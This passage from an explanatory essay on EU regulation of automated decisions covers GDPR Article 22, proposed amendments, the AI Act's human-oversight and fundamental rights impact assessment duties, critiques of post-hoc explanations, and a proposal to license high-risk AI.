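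Recruitment may be a better test of that. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment, including those that use AI, as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that volunteer will examine tools for screening candidates under both Article 22 and the related right of access. Employers often use such tools to rank or filter applicants before a recruiter sees them. If a recruiter reads only the twenty applications the software ranked highest, the regulators will have to decide whether anyone took a meaningful part in rejecting the rest.

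Article 22 is clearly enforceable, then, but enforcement has been slow and has gone furthest where no human was involved.

### Two proposals to rewrite Article 22

De Hert and Lazcoz (2021), in *Radical rewriting of Article 22 GDPR on machine decisions*, called for changes to the article itself. The working paper gives the wording of two. Article 22(1) would cover decisions "based on automated processing without meaningful human intervention", rather than those based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22(3) would give people a right to *meaningful* human intervention on request. The amendments would make the Working Party's interpretation binding law, so a controller could no longer argue that a token reviewer was enough.

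In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the data subject's "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement of when controllers may make them. The three existing grounds would remain, but the contract ground would apply "regardless of whether" a person could have made the decision instead.

De Hert and Lazcoz would bring more decisions under Article 22, including those that a person merely rubber-stamps, whereas the Commission would make it easier to automate decisions that the article already covers. Under the Commission's proposal, a bank could refuse loans automatically without having to show that it needed to automate the decision. The applicant would keep her safeguards under Article 22(3), but in practice she would more often have to request a review after the refusal, which Lazcoz and de Hert consider the weaker form of protection.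 The Commission's wording would at least give companies a clear answer to the long-running question of what "necessary" means in Article 22.

The Council seems to have been reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop those changes. A later draft again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. These were working drafts, and the position the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 may differ on this point.

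Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Rudl adds that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, a GDPR-OMNIBUS website that scores them on privacy.

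### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act starts earlier than the GDPR, at the design of the system. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

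- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output; and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a bank that uses a high-risk scoring system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Where the GDPR requires a DPIA, the bank must use the provider's information to carry it out. Lazcoz and de Hert had praised this requirement in the draft Act because it would give controllers technical information they could not easily produce themselves.

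Unlike Article 22, these duties bind the company that built the system, even if it never makes a decision about anyone. They also cover the assisted decisions that Article 22 leaves out, such as those where a loan officer makes the final decision.

In another respect, the AI Act gives people less protection, because it does not generally require a person to examine each decision and gives the applicant no right to a review. A bank could have a trained overseer who monitors the scoring system as a whole and never opens the applicant's file. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), which builds on Lazcoz and de Hert's framework, argues that both laws still lack sufficient detail on the quality of oversight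 and on how overseers fit into an organisation.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* postpones the obligations for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

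Article 14 was already in the Commission's draft when De Hert and Lazcoz published their rewrite of Article 22 in October 2021, so the Hub's work did not inspire it. That draft also included the list of what overseers must be able to do, with its warning about automation bias.

A later change to the deployer's duties is closer to a point in Lazcoz and de Hert's working paper. They observed in a footnote that a recital in the draft called for overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the article on users, as the draft called deployers, imposed no such obligation. The Council added one to its version in December 2022, Parliament proposed a more detailed duty in June 2023, and the final Article 26 includes the obligation. The legislators used almost the same words as the Commission's 2021 recital, which is a more likely source than the footnote.

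## Assessing and justifying systems before they are used

A refused loan applicant benefits from a right to an explanation only if she asks for one, understands it and can use it to get the refusal changed. Edwards and Veale doubted that many people would manage all three. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right creates the illusion of a remedy. They thought this had already happened with consent to data sharing, which once protected people's privacy but had become a formality online because hardly anyone reads the policies they agree to.

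Edwards and Veale wanted more attention to tools that work while companies are still designing their systems. Their reasons were mostly practical. Requests for access to data take time and persistence, and the people who use them well tend to be journalists or insiders who know how the company organises its data. An explanation of a single refusal also reveals little about discrimination, because a pattern such as rejecting women more often than men with similar finances appears only across many applicants. And the explanation comes after the refusal, often too late for the person who asked.

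### Explanations that suit the bank

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, added a technical objection about models too complex for anyone to read directly. The operator of such a model has to use a separate program to generate an explanation after the decision. This works reasonably well when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. But a bank explaining a decision to a customer who may challenge it has different interests from the customer, and no incentive to reveal a weakness.

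The bank can also choose which explanation to give, because a complex model usually has no single true reason for its output. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about a person described by 12 characteristics, and the results differed widely. The popular method SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first characteristic, whereas DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave most weight to the ninth. A bank could therefore pick the method whose explanation suits it, and an outsider would struggle to notice.

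A bank could select in the same way among counterfactuals, which the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An authority or court with access to the model could check the bank's choice, but the applicant cannot.

Explanations may also fail people simply because they are hard to follow. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision. The experts found them difficult to understand and said they gave too little information. The study was small, with nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, but most loan applicants would presumably understand such explanations no better than people who work on AI and law.

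The right still has value despite these criticisms. If CK had not asked for the credit agency's account, she would not have learned that it did not match her refusal. But the criticisms give lawmakers good reason to want safeguards that do not depend on individual requests.

### Several explanations from one assessment

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021), Kaminski and Malgieri thought the debate about the right to explanation had become too narrow. The GDPR gives rights to individuals and also imposes duties to manage the whole system. They saw the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Lazcoz and de Hert wanted to use to check human reviewers, as a way to connect the two. A controller can use what it learns about its algorithm during the assessment to explain the algorithm to different audiences.

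They call the result "multi-layered explanations". An earlier conference version, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* (2020), describes three layers:

- general information about the algorithm;
- explanations of how it affects particular groups; and
- a legal justification of individual decisions.

A bank might tell the public what its scoring system is for and which data it uses. It might then report how often the system refuses younger borrowers or recent migrants compared with other applicants. When the bank refuses someone, it might explain its reasons and why it was entitled to refuse them. Kaminski and Malgieri see this as a continuing process, so the bank would revise its explanations as it reassessed the system.

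The group layer partly answers Edwards and Veale, since it would show patterns that can't be seen in a single refusal. But the bank doesn't have to publish its DPIA, and has to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". Kaminski and Malgieri try to give the DPIA more legal force by treating it as one of the "suitable" safeguards under Article 22. If courts agreed, a bank that automated its refusals without a proper assessment could breach Article 22 as well as Article 35.

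### Justifying a refusal

In *"Just" Algorithms*, Malgieri (2021) asked controllers to justify their systems as well as explain them. An explanation describes how a system reached a result, whereas a justification measures the system against an external standard, which Malgieri takes from the data protection principles in Article 5 GDPR.

Suppose that a bank refuses an applicant because of two missed payments and her postcode. That sentence, if true, explains the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to show, among other things, that:

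- one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) allows it to automate the decision;
- the system does not discriminate or exploit the applicant's weaker position;
- it needs each type of data for this purpose, and did not collect the data for another;
- the data are correct and recent enough to matter; and
- the score really does predict who will repay.

The postcode could fail this test. If it mainly separates ethnic groups and adds little to the prediction, the refusal is unjustified even though the explanation is accurate. The applicant could not discover this from the explanation alone, because she would also need to know how the system treats other people.

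Gillis and Simons had made a similar argument earlier, in *Explanation < Justification* (2019). They wrote that institutions should have to justify their choices to someone with the power to penalise them, and that regulators are better placed for this role than isolated individuals. Malgieri turned the general idea into a checklist based on existing EU law.

The checklist does not remove the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues described, because a bank that can choose a convenient explanation can also write a flattering justification. Whether the justification can be trusted depends largely on who checks it.

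### A licence for high-risk AI

Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed that a public authority should check a system before anyone uses it. The proposal first appeared as the Hub's working paper No. 33, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). A developer would assess the risks of its system and certify the result itself. If the risks were high, the developer would then need approval from a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, and the law would treat the system as unlawful until the regulator approved it.

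Licensing would reverse the usual burden of proof. At present, a regulator that suspects a scoring system discriminates generally has to investigate and prove a breach, often against a company with far more money and expertise. Under licensing, the company would have to show that its system does not discriminate. The journal version, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023), was published online in November 2023 and sets five requirements for a licence: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

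Whether a system is appropriate depends on who uses it and for what. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of research on people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Machine learning found tremors in their earlier mouse movements that no human could have detected. A regulator could license doctors to use such signs for early diagnosis and refuse a license to a company that wanted to use them against the people who show them.

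They argue for acting in advance mainly because large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business and because banning a popular system can hurt people who have come to rely on it. They say such harm occurred in 2023, when the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. They support the Italian decisions but think a check before launch would have avoided the dilemma. Their evidence of harm to users is thin, since both press reports they cite for it concern Replika.

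Malgieri and Pasquale compare their licence with the GDPR and with the Commission's draft of the AI Act:

| | GDPR | Draft AI Act | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems | In principle any AI system, starting with the most troubling uses |
| Check before use | No general need for official approval | Conformity assessment | Approval by a public authority |
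| Standard | Article 5 principles, including fairness | Technical and organisational duties, such as data governance and human oversight | Principles similar to the GDPR's |
| Openness | Information for the people affected | Confidential technical documents | A public justification, or a summary of it |

The Brussels Privacy Hub paper calls the draft AI Act a "timid" version of its own idea because the draft covers too few systems, does not mention fairness and keeps the provider's documents secret. If anything, this criticism is too mild. The paper describes conformity assessment as a check by specialised bodies, but for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, both the draft and the final Act let providers assess their own systems, which is much weaker than requiring a licence.

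They argue that the accountability duty in Article 5(2) of the GDPR already creates a presumption that automated decisions are illegal. This reading is also open to question, because a duty to keep evidence is not a duty to win approval. EU law moved away from advance official checks when the GDPR replaced the 1995 directive, under which Italy and France had required authorisation for some sensitive or risky processing. According to the GDPR's preamble, the old duty to notify authorities had created costs without always improving protection.

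### Objections to licensing

The most obvious objection is the burden on companies, especially small ones. Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the largest companies. They suggest that duties might start, for example, once more than one million people use a system or are affected by it. They point to other laws with size thresholds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which has extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

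The threshold fits awkwardly with the proposal's aim of checking systems before they are used, because a new product usually reaches a million people only after its launch. Malgieri and Pasquale also concede that size is a poor guide to risk, since a start-up that scores students could do serious harm. They therefore prefer to give small companies lighter duties rather than exempt them completely.

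They answer several other objections:

- A company might meet the standards to get its licence and then drop them, so regulators could require audits and renewals.
- Regulators lack money, so applicants could pay fees, as drug companies do in the United States.
- Existing bodies may not understand questions of fundamental rights, but they could adapt with investment until better ones exist.
- American courts might see a licence as a limit on free speech, but they accept some neutral restrictions, such as permits for parades.

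Edwards and Veale warned that private certification schemes hesitate to punish the members who pay for them. A public regulator funded by fees is in a stronger position, because companies cannot switch to another one, but it could still come to depend on the industry's money.

Malgieri and Pasquale do not say on what grounds a regulator should refuse a licence or what resources it would need, and these are large gaps. Every scoring system makes some errors, and a regulator has to know how many are too many before it can decide on an application. The final AI Act did not adopt a general licence of this kind.

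### The 2023 appeal

By the time the licensing article appeared, Malgieri was also campaigning for a more modest measure, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It obliges an organisation that uses a high-risk system to consider in advance how the system might affect people's rights. The European Parliament had included a FRIA in its June 2023 version of the AI Act, as Article 29a. That article would have required almost every deployer of a listed high-risk system to carry out a FRIA, and a deployer without a detailed plan to reduce the risks could not have gone on to use the system.

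Opponents called the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) redundant because the GDPR already required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). In *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion on the website of the campaign group Avaaz, Lawrence-Archer (2023) replied that the two overlap only in part. A DPIA is necessary only where someone processes personal data. Police could, for example, use anonymous crime statistics to send more patrols into areas with many minority residents without having to carry out a DPIA. Lawrence-Archer also pointed to official guidance from France, the Netherlands and Ireland that concentrates on data security and privacy. He was writing on a client's instructions, but his point about personal data is hard to dispute.

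The Brussels Privacy Hub published its appeal on 12 September 2023, while Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text. Malgieri launched it with Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino and Vincenzo Tiani of the Hub. According to the announcement that Tafani circulated, *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, they feared that the negotiators would water down Parliament's version. They wanted to keep it, and in particular to secure:

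- clear parameters for assessing the impact on fundamental rights;
- public summaries of the results;
- participation by affected people, especially vulnerable ones; and
- the involvement of independent public authorities in the assessment or in audits.

The announcement mentions just over 100 academic signatories, and Holistic AI's *Leading Academics Call for Strengthened Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment and Audit Mechanisms* counts more than 110. By late September, the Italian news agency ANSA was reporting more than 150. The d.pia.lab, an impact assessment laboratory at the Hub's own university, lists its director among the signatories.

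### What Article 27 kept

The negotiators kept the FRIA, which became Article 27 of the AI Act, but they narrowed it considerably.

The signatories had wanted both public and private organisations to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Article 27 of the AI Act requires them of public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It covers other private companies only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank must therefore carry out a FRIA before it uses an AI system to score loan applicants, but an ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants need not, although the Act also treats recruitment as high-risk.

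The signatories got part of what they asked for on parameters. Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise. The European Commission's AI Office must supply a questionnaire as a template. But Article 27 does not specify how serious a risk must be before the deployer has to act on it, and it omits the duty Parliament had proposed not to use a system without a plan to reduce the risks.

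The duty to publish still applies mainly to the public sector. Public authorities must enter a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in an EU database when they register their use of a system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. A bank sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority and does not have to show them to its customers.

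The final text did least to meet the demand for participation. Parliament's text would have required deployers, except small and medium-sized companies, to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. Article 27 contains no such duty, and the preamble says only that deployers could involve these groups where appropriate.

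Independent authorities play a limited role in the assessment. The market surveillance authority learns the results after the deployer has finished, and does not have to approve them. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents under another article of the Act, but nobody has to consult them during the assessment.

The appeal may have helped keep the FRIA in the Act, but it cannot have put it there, because Parliament had adopted its version three months earlier. Many others were also campaigning for it. More than 60 civil society organisations signed a letter on 28 September 2023, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI*. European Civic Forum's *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023) names the three networks that coordinated the letter, and the Hub is not among them.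 Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* and an open letter published by AlgorithmWatch (2023) demanded, in identical words, that all deployers conduct and publish FRIAs. In October, a joint letter on Amnesty International's website (2023) urged Parliament's negotiators not to let the FRIA be weakened.

Avaaz (2023) tried to show that businesses would accept the duty. It polled 800 people working in small and medium-sized companies in Spain, which held the Council presidency at the time, and reported that 85 per cent supported such a legal requirement. The Hub's appeal added academic authority to this campaign. But the parts of the FRIA that survived were already in Parliament's text and had many supporters, so the Hub's influence on the outcome is impossible to isolate.

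### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for listed high-risk uses. Even after that date, a bank may not have to assess a scoring system that was already in service unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have a fixed deadline for their older systems.

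It is less clear whether Article 86, the right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI, applies yet. The Commission's proposal for the amendments delayed the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Article 27, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that wording, Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could argue that the provision classifying credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover decisions based on it. Until then, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated would do better to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

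The Hub has worked on how deployers should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. CPDP's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the AI Act* describes a workshop the Hub held in May 2025 with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Civil society groups, academics and human rights bodies presented a draft method meant to inform the AI Office's template. Participants tested whether deployers, especially public ones, could use it to judge how severe and how likely a harm would be. A good template could supply some of the parameters missing from Article 27, but it cannot extend the duty to carry out an assessment to private employers.

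Malgieri has also returned to participation by affected people, the demand that fared worst in the negotiations. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) examines how the people affected by AI can take part in governing it, and notes that privacy law, long centred on the individual, is paying more attention to harm to groups. Deployers can already invite such groups to contribute to a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but Article 27 of the AI Act does not require it, so a bank can carry out its assessment without consulting borrowers.
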